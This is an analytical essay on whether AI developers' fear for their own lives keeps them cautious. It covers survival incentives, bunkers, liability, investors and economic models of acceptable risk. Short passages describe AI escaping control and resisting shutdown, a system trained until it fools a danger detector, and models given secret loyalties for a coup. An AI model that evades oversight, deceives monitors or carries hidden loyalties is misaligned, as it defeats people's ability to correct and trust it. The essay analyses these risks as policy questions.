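# AI developers' own survival as an incentive against catastrophe

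## What is the argument from developers' own survival?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at almost every kind of mental work. Many researchers think such systems could kill everyone, and some of the companies' leaders agree. A common reply is that this danger gives those leaders a strong reason to be careful. If the head of an AI company builds something that kills everyone, they die too, along with their family, staff and investors, and nobody benefits from the profits. So they won't build it, or at least won't release it until they are confident it is safe.

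If the wish to stay alive already makes AI companies keep the risk to a level everyone else could accept, governments have much less to do. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating the most advanced AI, advises policymakers against relying on self-regulation, on the ground that the incentives of frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI systems of their time) only partly match the public interest. Since only people have lives to lose, the argument from survival is really about the companies' executives, researchers and large shareholders. Their survival stake is what they personally stand to lose, above all their lives, if AI causes a catastrophe.

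### What people fear

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines catastrophic risks as high-impact, irreversible damage from AI development, and gives loss of control and severe misuse as examples. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, and people can no longer correct it or turn it off. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes a 2020 passage in which the AI researcher Richard Ngo worried that humanity might become "only Earth's second most powerful 'species'". Misuse means that the system follows the instructions of someone with a harmful goal, such as making a weapon capable of mass killing.

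Writers on the subject also use the term "existential risk", which covers more than extinction. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, includes a drastic fall in the human population over thousands of years, and a future in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices about their destiny. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that the misbehaviour of many separate systems could add up to disaster even if no single launch caused it. The argument from survival fits sudden extinction best, because sudden extinction would kill everyone, including the developers.

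### Who makes the argument

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, gave one of the clearest statements of this argument in an August 2019 interview, published as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He guessed, "extremely roughly", a 90% chance that AI would not wipe out humanity by working against it, even without extra effort from people who specialise in long-term risks. One of his reasons was that the institutions developing AI would probably be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

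Shah's interviewers asked whether competition would push people to build more powerful AI despite safety failures. He mostly doubted it. Nuclear deterrence, he said, depends on being able to hurt the other side, whereas with AI, "if the destruction happens, that affects you too". He granted that he might be a bit worried if the United States and China both believed that whoever first built artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in every area) would win everything. Even then, he thought people would take significantly less risk, because extinction is worse than losing.

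Shah offered the developers' wish to live in support of a larger argument, that AI would improve gradually, fail in small ways before large ones, and give researchers time to fix what went wrong. If AI instead leapt from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at about 70%, maybe more, though he trusted this number even less than his others. Developers would want to live just as much in that scenario, so on Shah's account the wish to survive protects people mainly when developers have warnings and time to act on them.

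Matthew Barnett, a writer who favours faster AI development, has defended a narrower point. Someone had claimed that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had no cause to worry about an AI disaster because he had no children and was having a bunker built. Barnett replied, "If AI causes human extinction, Sam Altman would die along with everyone else." He thought that a bunker probably wouldn't help, and that a survivor would still have lost countless people they knew, the world economy and most of what makes life pleasant. His reply rebuts the idea that Altman is selfishly hastening a catastrophe he expects to escape. It doesn't establish that Altman will be careful enough, and Barnett doesn't claim that it does. He says his own case for speed depends in large part on the risk being low.

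Altman has come close to making this argument himself. In a 2026 interview reported by Fox News (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says he hopes his interviewer doesn't let her...*), he mentioned that people often ask whether fatherhood makes him feel more responsible. "My highest order bit is to not destroy the world with AI," he said, using a programmer's term for the most significant digit. He added that nothing else matters if that happens. A year earlier, he said that many people had told him they were happy about the child because he would now make better decisions for humanity (Smith, 2025, *Sam Altman says colleagues are glad he's a dad now*). He answered that he had really wanted to get it right before he had a child. The well-wishers and the critic with the bunker theory both assume that how careful Altman is depends on how much he personally has to lose, though they disagree about how much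 that is.

Some of the clearest versions of the argument come from opponents who state it in order to rebut it. *People will try to make ASI*, a dialogue about artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), opens with a character called Bob saying that people won't build it if it would kill them. His fuller argument, which is close to Shah's, is that small catastrophes will come before large ones, and that people will coordinate once the small ones arrive because no one wants to die.

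*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a puzzled reader who asks why anyone is trying to build superintelligence if it would kill everyone, given that "If everyone dies, they die too". The reader reasons in the opposite direction from Bob, who predicts that developers will hold back if the danger is real. Seeing that developers are not holding back, the reader suspects that the danger isn't real. This reasoning treats the developers' behaviour as evidence about the technology, which is only sensible if the developers are good judges of the technology.

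### The premises

Set out in order, the argument looks like this:

1. The catastrophe would reach the developers themselves.
2. They would lose more by it than they expect to gain by proceeding.
3. They see the risk accurately.
4. Their own caution lowers the risk.
5. So they will be cautious enough.

The conclusion needs all four premises, but the everyday form of the argument mentions only that developers would die too. It leaves out the comparison of losses and gains. Executives choose between options with different probabilities of death and different rewards, not between certain death and a slightly smaller fortune. People tend to pass over this comparison because it seems obvious that nothing could be worth dying for.

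Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), describes someone who must either deploy the largest AI model so far or try to call the project off. They believe that models become a threat to humanity at some unknown size, and they put the chance that this model is the dangerous one at 1%. They care a lot about the future of humanity, but less than ten times as much as they care about their career. A 1% risk to humanity's future therefore matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career. Calling off the project would hurt their career badly, so they deploy the model even though they know about the risk and care about it. Their 1% estimate may also be sound.

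Grace's example concerns the value a person places on humanity, but the same calculation applies to their own life. If a project carries a 1% risk of killing a developer, and calling it off would remove that risk entirely, stopping is in their interest only if they value their life at more than a hundred times what they would lose by stopping. Many people do value their lives that highly, so the argument may well hold at 1%. At a 0.01% risk, the condition is much harder to meet, because they would have to value their lives at more than ten thousand times what they would lose.

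The incentive to survive also depends on the risk developers perceive, which may differ from the real risk. Some heads of AI companies have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more while continuing to build, and others in the field dismiss the danger. *People will try to make ASI* warns that a company whose detector signals danger may keep training the system until the signal stops, and may in the process teach the system to fool the detector. The company would have acted on its wish to survive, but become more confident without good reason.

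A developer who expects a rival to build the same system anyway gives up the prize by holding back and may still die. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, David Krueger described developers who are scared of what they are about to build and who tell themselves that somebody else will do it if they don't.

### Why a survival stake is unlike the fear of a lawsuit

Companies already have ordinary incentives to avoid disasters. Carlsmith lists several that would discourage decision-makers from deploying a system they knew to be unsafe. An unreliable product may not sell, and lawsuits, regulators and bad press cost money. The decision-makers may also fear for themselves and their loved ones, and they may care about other people. Carlsmith is right to separate these incentives, because they fail under different conditions.

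Legal and commercial penalties deter a company only if courts, regulators and customers will be around to impose them. They were after the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, which by Carlsmith's account cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. After an extinction, nobody would be left to impose a penalty. Even in lesser disasters, the threat of damages is limited because, as *From Principles to Rules* notes, the harm could exceed anything the developer could pay. Developers' fear of their own death needs no court to enforce it, and executives can't transfer that risk to an insurer. In Carlsmith's illustration, everyone involved in creating a doomsday virus has a strong incentive to make sure that it never gets out.

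On the other hand, the penalties from lawsuits and bad press vary with the harm. A firm that ships a slightly faulty product suffers a small penalty, and both the firm and its competitors learn from it. Developers can't learn from their own extinction, so the survival incentive can only work through what they predict, which makes it unusually dependent on good judgement. It also does nothing to prevent harms that don't affect developers. For example, an executive who is at no risk of being denied a loan by a biased algorithm has no selfish reason to fear biased lending.

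People sometimes point to other industries as reassurance about AI developers. Drug companies compete hard to be first, yet Carlsmith observes that there is no general race to the bottom on drug safety. He suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability may have raised the minimum level of safety. If so, the industry's record is little evidence of how well drug companies would behave if executives' fear of being harmed by their own drugs were the only restraint.

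### How careful is "cautious enough"?

Most of the disagreement is over the last word of the conclusion. On the weakest reading, developers merely prefer that no catastrophe happen, which is nearly trivial. *Focusing on longevity research as a way to avoid the AI*, a forum post by someone who fears death from AI, grants that the people pushing AI forward don't want to die, and then asks why they are taking the risk. There are a few exceptions. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, wondering whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all. But hardly anyone argues for regulation on the grounds that AI executives want to die.

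A stronger conclusion is that developers will devote some money or staff to preventing a catastrophe, or accept some delay. This also seems likely, and it is roughly what Shah predicted when he spoke of significantly less risky behaviour, but it leaves open how much they will do. Safety spending is also weak evidence that developers are motivated by their own survival, because some of it would be profitable anyway. Carlsmith remarks, for example, that nobody could sell many house-cleaning robots that killed people's cats.

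The main dispute is whether developers will keep the risk as low as the public would want. One reason they might not is externalities, which are harms that fall on people other than those whose choices cause them. A factory that pollutes a river keeps the profit while people downstream bear the harm, so it pollutes more than everyone together would choose. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a similar case, in which an AI system with a faulty goal is built into a critical service and its failure harms a large part of society that never dealt with the company. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts, found that the people judged most vulnerable to AI risks were generally not the ones judged most responsible for them, and it concludes that voluntary action by developers is not sufficient. But many of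 the risks it covers would leave developers unharmed, so its result is weaker evidence about extinction than about AI harms in general.

Extinction is an unusual externality because it would also kill the people who caused it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts conventional externalities, where a third party bears all the harm, with an AI catastrophe, which would strike every competitor in the race. Carlsmith makes a related comparison with climate change. Someone who burns fuel suffers little personal harm from it, and only much later, whereas an AI disaster could harm those responsible enormously and in some cases immediately. Developers' stake in their own survival therefore closes part of the gap between private and public interest, which critics miss when they treat AI companies as ordinary polluters.

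It is less clear how much of the gap the developer's own survival closes. A coach driver on a mountain road will die with the passengers if the coach goes over the edge, so nobody expects the driver to aim for it. But a driver offered a large bonus for arriving early will take the bends faster than the passengers would like, whether there are five of them or fifty. The driver differs from the passengers in having the bonus, and perhaps a taste for speed. In the same way, a selfish developer could settle on roughly the risk that an ordinary person would accept, provided that the two stood to gain about as much from AI and felt the same way about danger. Grace's claim that a person who risks humanity for private gain will take more risk than is best for society depends on the gain being private. The founder of a successful AI company can expect wealth, fame and power that almost nobody else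 will share.

How closely a developer's self-interest matches the public's also depends on whether the public includes future generations. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* notes that future generations cannot penalise a company for harming them. A developer's fear for their own life protects those generations only incidentally. Barnett rejects any moral view on which the vast number of possible future people outweighs everyone now alive. If he is right and the gains are widely shared, the risk a selfish developer would accept is fairly close to the right level. But people who think extinction is terrible mainly because it would prevent so many future lives will find that risk far too high, even if everyone alive today would accept it.

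## Which AI catastrophes would harm the developers themselves?

The first premise, that a catastrophe would harm the developers, is most convincing for extinction. But people also worry about smaller AI disasters, and in some of these the developers would be safe, or even better off. How much they would lose also depends on whether they run the company, work for it or own shares in it.

### Disasters that kill

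An AI system that escaped human control and began killing people would have little reason to spare its makers. It might even target them early, since they know best how to retrain it or switch it off. Altman seems to think his money wouldn't save him. In a conversation reported by Business Insider, he said he had "structures" but no bunker, and added, "None of this is gonna help if AGI [artificial general intelligence] goes wrong." If people survived but never regained control, the founders would lose their companies and influence, though they might still live comfortably.

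An engineered pandemic is different because it would probably kill some people and spare others. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1% chance of enabling a pandemic that kills 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. A developer as vulnerable as the average person would have only a 0.01% chance of dying from the release. At a risk that low, as the previous section showed, a purely selfish developer could easily decide to go ahead. Developers have somewhat more at stake than their own lives, since they could also lose friends, family and much of their wealth. But rich people can isolate themselves early and pay for good medical care, so an executive's risk is probably below average. Most employees would face a risk closer to the public's.

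The legal scholar Gabriel Weil treats the risk that an AI system helps terrorists build a bioweapon as an externality, meaning that developers don't bear it themselves. This isn't strictly true, because a virus can infect an AI researcher as easily as anyone else. But it is nearly true in the example above, since the developer bears a tiny part of an enormous harm.

A large cyberattack would put developers in even less danger. If attackers used an AI model to shut down a country's power grid and hospitals for several weeks, thousands of people might die, but few of them would be AI executives. The executives could still lose their jobs, and their company could lose customers and lawsuits. According to an article in the legal publication Lawfare, frontier developers already face considerable liability under existing law if their negligence leads to physical harm or property damage. These risks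 give developers a commercial reason to prevent an attack, but not a fear for their lives. A company that sells AI for network defense might even gain customers afterward.

### What a private refuge is good for

Several technology executives have somewhere to retreat to. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta trains large AI models, owns an estate of almost 1,000 hectares in Hawaii. According to Kommersant's *Бункерный синдром охватил богачей*, a Russian newspaper report on the bunkers of the rich, its plans include an underground shelter of more than 460 square metres with a blast-resistant door. Zuckerberg denies that it is a doomsday bunker. In a BBC report that SoylentNews reposted, he says it is "like a basement".

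Altman said about ten years ago that he had stored gold, drinking water, antibiotics and gas masks, as Kommersant also reports. He planned to shelter in a remote part of California or fly to New Zealand with the investor Peter Thiel. More recently he told a podcast host that he had basements made of heavily reinforced concrete, but that he wouldn't call them a bunker (Ammon News' *OpenAI CEO reveals his safety plan amid ‘people dropping bombs again'*).

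The remark most directly about AI came from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. In 2023 he told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," according to a book by the journalist Karen Hao quoted in Fortune (2025). He reasoned that governments around the world would want such a powerful technology, so the scientists would need protection. The bunker was therefore meant to keep out other people, and his remark doesn't show that he expected to survive an AI system that tried to kill him.

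Owners of refuges may have motives other than AI, so not every refuge is evidence about it. *Como os bilionários da tecnologia estão se preparando para o fim* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, lists war, climate disasters and popular anger at concentrated wealth among these motives. The article also repeats an estimate by Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires have some form of "apocalypse insurance". His estimate includes discreet houses abroad as well as bunkers, and a billionaire might buy a house in New Zealand for the scenery. Altman already had his stockpile years before ChatGPT was released.

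A refuge helps most in a disaster that is violent but brief. Its owner could live through two months without electricity or food deliveries, or avoid riots. It would also help in a pandemic if the owner got inside before catching the virus and had enough supplies to wait for a vaccine. Over several years it would become much less useful, because machines break down and people need doctors. The owner would also have to trust the staff. A billionaire's former bodyguard told the BBC that in a real emergency his team's first priority would be to eliminate the boss and take the bunker.

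A bunker would be close to useless against a hostile AI system that had already defeated the world's armies. The system could find the entrance in the builder's records or wait for the food to run out. Private refuges therefore weaken developers' personal stake in preventing medium-sized disasters, but hardly affect their stake in preventing extinction. They also widen the gap between leaders and staff, because few employees could afford one. Shelters from the Czech firm Oppidum start at 7.5 million euros, according to Exame.

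### Seizing power

A coup is the clearest case of a catastrophe that could benefit the people who cause it while harming almost everyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Coups* that seizing a country has always required many people's help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and the coup fails if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do this work, a handful of people could seize power without anyone else's cooperation.

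"AI-Enabled Coups" describes several ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into its models, which would behave normally while governments and armies adopted them, and later act on that person's behalf. The leaders of a company or government project could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons and break into other people's computers. Secret loyalties and exclusive access are easiest to arrange from inside a frontier developer, so the people whose self-interest is supposed to protect the public are also among those best placed to attempt a coup.

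Failed plotters often end up in prison or dead, and fear of this restrains people who might attempt a coup today. AI would weaken that restraint if it made success more likely and plots harder to detect. But leaders who had replaced every human soldier and official with AI would face a new danger, because they would depend completely on the systems' obedience. If the systems turned out to have other aims, they could take over much more easily because they would already be running the army and the government.

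Most people at AI companies, including most of the bosses, would lose from a coup. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that almost everyone has an interest in preventing such an outcome, including most of today's powerful people, who might lose to their rivals. Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview on the subject, says that people at AI companies that aren't in the lead share this interest. Investors would keep their property only if the new rulers let them.

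*Letter to Heads of AI labs*, an open letter urging those executives to shut down their companies, roughly estimates a 25% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2030. If it does, the letter gives a 30% chance of human extinction and a 40% chance that the winner of the race becomes permanent world dictator. It gives the head of a leading company a one in three chance of being that winner. Together, these guesses imply that the executive has a 7.5% chance of dying with everyone else, a 6.7% chance of living under someone else's dictatorship and a 3.3% chance of becoming dictator.

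The author admits that the numbers are guesswork, and the letter is meant to persuade. Still, it seems right that as long as nobody knows who would win, a world in which someone seizes power is a bad prospect for most contenders. But a contender who accepts this could either help prevent all coups or try harder to win, and the numbers are compatible with both. And a leader already far ahead has much better odds.

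### Losing influence slowly

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and until now ideas have spread only if people passed them on. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to serve people weakens. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to please voters, and may then pass laws that let AI replace workers even faster. People might permanently lose the ability to steer their societies. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to extinction, because human flourishing takes a lot of resources. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes a group of such accounts, which offer an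 alternative to the older scenario where AI systems rapidly seize control.

Developers would profit from the early stages of gradual disempowerment, since income would move from wages to the owners of capital, and founders of AI companies own a lot of it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Davidson, who also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, accepts that ordinary citizens might lose their influence but finds it hard to see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies could lose theirs. He assumes that researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend. The leaders would then have wealth, formal power and truthful AI advisers to warn them of trouble, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. At worst, he suggests, they could wait in a bunker while AI systems competed on their behalf. He guesses that the disempowerment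 of all humans despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Davidson may overestimate how much freedom these leaders would have. If rivals hand their decisions to faster AI systems, a chief executive who insists on deciding everything personally may lose market share and then their job. A head of state who slowed the army's decisions would face similar pressure.

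Davidson himself sketches a version of the scenario that he finds more convincing than he expected. In it, about 20 frontier companies and several rival blocs compete, and those who deploy slightly misaligned AI get ahead. People come to think it is fine for AI systems to sometimes pursue their own ends. Developers do less and less research into what people are losing, because the results make them look bad. A minority who see the problem keep some control through their investments, but their share shrinks.

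If something like this happened, the developers would lose too, but later than almost everyone else. Today's executives might have died of old age by then. Someone who cared only about their own life and fortune would have little reason to give up profits now to prevent it.

### What investors stand to lose

Mass job loss might be good for shareholders in AI companies. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden advance in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so that the household consumes a quarter less than before. With the model's numbers, dividends from AI shares rise to 3.2 times their previous level. Ordinary investors therefore have a reason to buy AI shares as partial insurance against losing their income. Founders and early investors also hold stakes that the public cannot buy.

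Chen wrote the specification and had AI agents produce the analysis, and he warns that one of its propositions, on when households would block AI development, is incorrect as written. The basic mechanism, which doesn't depend on that proposition, is that people who own the systems that replace workers can gain from the replacement, unless unrest or new taxes take the gains away. Employees of AI companies could both lose and gain, because their work may be automated too but many of them own shares.

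Other disasters would cost the company money, but limited liability caps its shareholders' losses. Victims can claim the company's assets, but they normally can't make its shareholders pay the rest. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders lose their $1 trillion and the victims go without at least $4 trillion of what they are owed. The victims may recover much less than $1 trillion, because most of an AI company's value comes from expected future profits, which would disappear after the disaster.

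The cap increases the risk that shareholders want the company to take. Suppose the company can launch a product that will add $100 billion to its value if all goes well, but might cause the $5 trillion disaster. Shareholders who care only about their average return will favour the launch if the chance of disaster is below about 9%, the point at which a 91% chance of gaining $100 billion roughly balances a 9% chance of losing $1 trillion. If they had to pay for all the damage, they would reject any chance above about 2%. Between 2% and 9%, the launch is profitable for them on average even though its expected damage exceeds its expected gains, assuming nobody else benefits from the product.

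Diversification makes investors even less worried. A pension fund with 1% of its money in the company loses only that 1% if the company fails. But the fund probably also owns shares in businesses that the disaster damages, so it has more reason to want caution than an investor who holds only AI shares. A founder whose fortune is nearly all in one company has far more to lose, as some bank executives did in 2008, but even they normally keep any wealth held elsewhere.

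Lawyers have proposed ways to make developers bear more of the cost. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil points out that no plausible insurance policy would cover the damages for a million deaths. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages in smaller cases, so that a company pays in advance for the larger disasters it risked. Another article in Lawfare proposes making frontier companies jointly liable for damage beyond what one of them can pay. In the example above, the company's competitors would owe the missing $4 trillion, so they would have a strong reason to monitor that company.

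Neither proposal would let anyone collect damages after extinction, and investors have little power to punish a company through the stock market for risking it. An investor who thinks a company is reckless can normally sell its shares and buy safer ones, but this offers no protection against extinction, because no asset is worth anything to its owner after everyone is dead. In Chen's model, a higher chance of extinction does narrow the valuation gap between AI shares and other shares, because it removes some of the futures in which AI shares pay especially well. But this affects careful and reckless AI companies alike.

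The danger could still show up in interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that under standard economic theory a risk of extinction would raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) explains that people who might not be around later would rather spend their money now, so borrowers have to offer them more to save. In the simplest version of the theory, a 1% yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to the rate. But rates would also rise if people expected AI to make them much richer, so a high rate wouldn't show which outcome they expected. Higher rates would also make borrowing more expensive for every company, including those that had nothing to do with the danger.

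The table sets out who would gain and lose in each case.

| Catastrophe | Leaders | Employees | Investors | Do developers share the public's loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction through loss of control | Die | Die | Die, and no asset pays out | Fully |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Gain wealth and power at first; lose late, if at all | Gain from shares, but probably lose influence before their bosses do | Gain as income moves from wages to capital; may lose later | Late or never |
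| Seizure of power with AI's help | Successful plotters gain; their rivals lose | A few insiders may gain; most lose | Keep their property only if the new rulers allow it | Most do, but the plotters don't |
| Engineered pandemic | Some risk of death, which wealth and a refuge reduce | Roughly the public's risk of death | Some risk of death, plus limited financial losses | Partly |
| Large cyberattack | Little physical danger; may lose jobs and wealth | Little physical danger; may lose jobs | Lose at most what they invested | Slightly |
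| Mass job loss | Gain | May lose jobs but gain from shares | Gain, unless unrest or taxes intervene | Mostly not |

### If extinction is what matters most

A defender of the survival argument can accept everything in the table and reply that developers share everyone else's fate most fully in the worst case, extinction. On this view, governments can deal with unemployment and cyberattacks through ordinary laws, and the developers' fear of death would protect the public from the one disaster nobody could recover from.

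Given this reply, the first premise holds for sudden extinction. But a wide range of disasters would be too large for lawsuits to deter and too small to threaten the executives personally. Suppose an AI system helps someone kill a million people. The company would go bankrupt long before it had paid for all the deaths, so its shareholders would lose no more than if half a million people had died. The executives would be in little danger themselves, because a million people is only about one in 8,000 of the world's population.

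Developers can't always separate the risk of extinction from other outcomes, because a new system might slightly raise the chance that everyone dies while also making its owners much richer or giving them a chance to seize power. A leader who expects to do well if people survive has more reason to accept some risk of extinction.

Extinction might also follow from a series of steps that each benefit the developers. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, companies profit whenever they hand more work to AI, and their leaders may not be in personal danger until the process is very hard to reverse. By then, the leaders might be unable to save themselves, however much they wanted to.

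## How much risk of death would a self-interested developer accept?

Even developers who would certainly die in a catastrophe may be willing to risk one. The risk they would accept depends on what they expect to gain if all goes well. A person's acceptable-risk threshold is the highest probability of death at which they would still proceed, and it is easy to work out for someone who cares only about themselves.

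Give death a value of 0, and give the life the developer would have without the gamble a value of 1. If the project succeeds, their life is worth 1 + g, where g is the improvement. With a probability p of death, going ahead is worth (1 − p)(1 + g) on average, while refusing is worth 1. So the developer proceeds when

p < g/(1 + g).

The highest risk of death a self-interested developer would accept depends on how much better success would make their life (g). They judge this improvement by their own values, so it isn't the same as how much richer they would be. The threshold is just under 2% if success would make their life 2% better (g = 0.02), and about 33% if it would make their life 50% better (g = 0.5).

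The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. For a passenger with 40 years left to live, five minutes is about one four-millionth of the rest of their life. By the formula, they should accept a risk of at most about one in four million, so the jump is about 40,000 times too dangerous. But the offer is easy to refuse because it saves so little time, and the head of an AI company has much more to gain.

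### What more money can add

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks what risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. He first assumes that AI raises only consumption, meaning what people can buy. (His answers change a great deal if AI also lengthens lives.) He measures how good a year of life is with a standard formula:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

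where c is consumption and γ is risk aversion, or how fast extra wealth loses its value. When γ is exactly 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c. The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead, which has a value of 0. Jones sets it so that a year of an average American's life is worth six times what they consume in a year, since the usual estimates are about $250,000 and $40,000.

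If average consumption today is 1 and γ is 2, the formula becomes 7 − 1/c. An average life then scores 6. Doubling a person's consumption raises the score to 6.5, and multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9, but the score never reaches 7, however rich the person becomes. By the threshold formula, a self-interested person would therefore accept at most a one in seven chance of death, even in exchange for unlimited wealth. With γ at 3, the limit is one in 13. With γ at 1, the score has no ceiling, and each doubling of consumption adds about 0.7 however rich the person already is.

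People would probably get richer even without advanced AI, which makes the gamble less attractive. Jones assumes their consumption would grow by 2% a year in that case. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction that he finds worth taking.

| Risk aversion (γ) | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI makes consumption unlimited at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
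| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

If γ is exactly 1, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses values above 1.

In a simpler version of the model, people choose how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year. With γ at 1, they run it for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer if they survive but carries a 33% total risk of extinction. With γ at 2, they stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%, and with γ at 3, they stop at a total risk of 2%.

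But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, nobody in the model switches the AI on, even with γ at 1. A year of life is worth six years' consumption, so a 2% chance of losing it is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and the AI adds only 10%. An online extension of the paper, also titled *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year to this simpler version. In one case, this reduces the optimal length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

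Jones points out that rich people should be less willing to take such gambles, because extra money is less useful to them. This supports the survival argument, since the founders of successful AI companies are already rich. With γ at 2, the life of a founder who spends 100 times as much as the average American already scores 6.99 out of a possible 7, so even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only about one in 700. Founders this rich who wanted only money would be more cautious than the general public, and much more cautious than the world's poor, who have the most to gain from growth.

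With γ at 1, however, the same founder would accept an 18% chance of death in exchange for ten times the consumption. Nobody knows which value describes the people who run AI companies. Jones has suggested that they may tolerate more risk than the average person, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. They may also want things other than consumption. Being the first to build superintelligence could add much more to a founder's life than a second billion dollars.

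In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, said he might accept as much as a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He called this number his "Faust parameter". He also put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at around 2%, but that is an estimate of the danger, which is independent of how much risk he would accept.

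Häggström warns against applying such a threshold separately to each new AI model. If every release carries a 2% risk, humanity is more likely to be extinct than alive after 35 releases. Self-interested developers could avoid this by checking how much each release would still add to their lives. With γ at 2, someone who starts with average consumption can't sensibly take a series of gambles for money whose combined risk of death exceeds one in seven, because the total gain is limited. Without that limit, the combined risk can approach 100% even though each gamble was worth taking at the time.

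### The price of a small risk

Governments use a figure called the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying at work in return for $1,000 more pay. On average, one of them will die, and together they will have received $10 million, which is the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) mentions job choices and consumer purchases among the private decisions in which people weigh safety against money.

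Jones (2025) calculates in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. That is more than annual US GDP per person. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, uses a value of $14.2 million, which would raise the sum to $142,000.

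By these numbers, purely selfish people should want to spend a lot on AI safety. In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction is 1%, it arrives after ten years, and enough spending could halve it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national income every year. When he varies the assumptions, the best amount averages about 8%, but it is zero in a third of his simulations, because the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. For comparison, he notes that the United States lost nearly 4% of its income to reduced economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

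The $10 million figure works only for small risks. Applied to certain death, it would imply that people would give up their lives for $10 million, but hardly anyone would, because they couldn't spend the money. The figure is too low well before death is certain. In Jones's formula with γ at 2, about 6% more consumption for life makes up for a 1% risk of death. For a 10% risk, the person would need three times their old consumption, far more than the 60% increase that would be proportional to the risk. Above a risk of one in seven, no sum would be enough.

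It also doesn't show how much billionaires value their own lives. Surveys and wage data mostly describe people with ordinary incomes, and the value for very rich people depends heavily on γ. For the founder who spends 100 times the average, Jones's formula gives about $1.8 billion if γ is 1 and about $117 billion if γ is 2.

### One life each

A developer has only one life to lose, however many other people would die. Population size cancels out of Jones's equations because a larger population multiplies the gains from success as well as the deaths. Jones therefore treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He adds that many people feel the two are not equivalent.

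The driver's bonus stands for what the founder alone would gain, such as money, power and a place in history. Suppose that success would make an ordinary person's life 2% better but the founder's life 50% better. The public would then accept a risk of up to 2%, and the founder up to 33%. At any risk in between, the founder would want to go ahead and the public would want them to stop.

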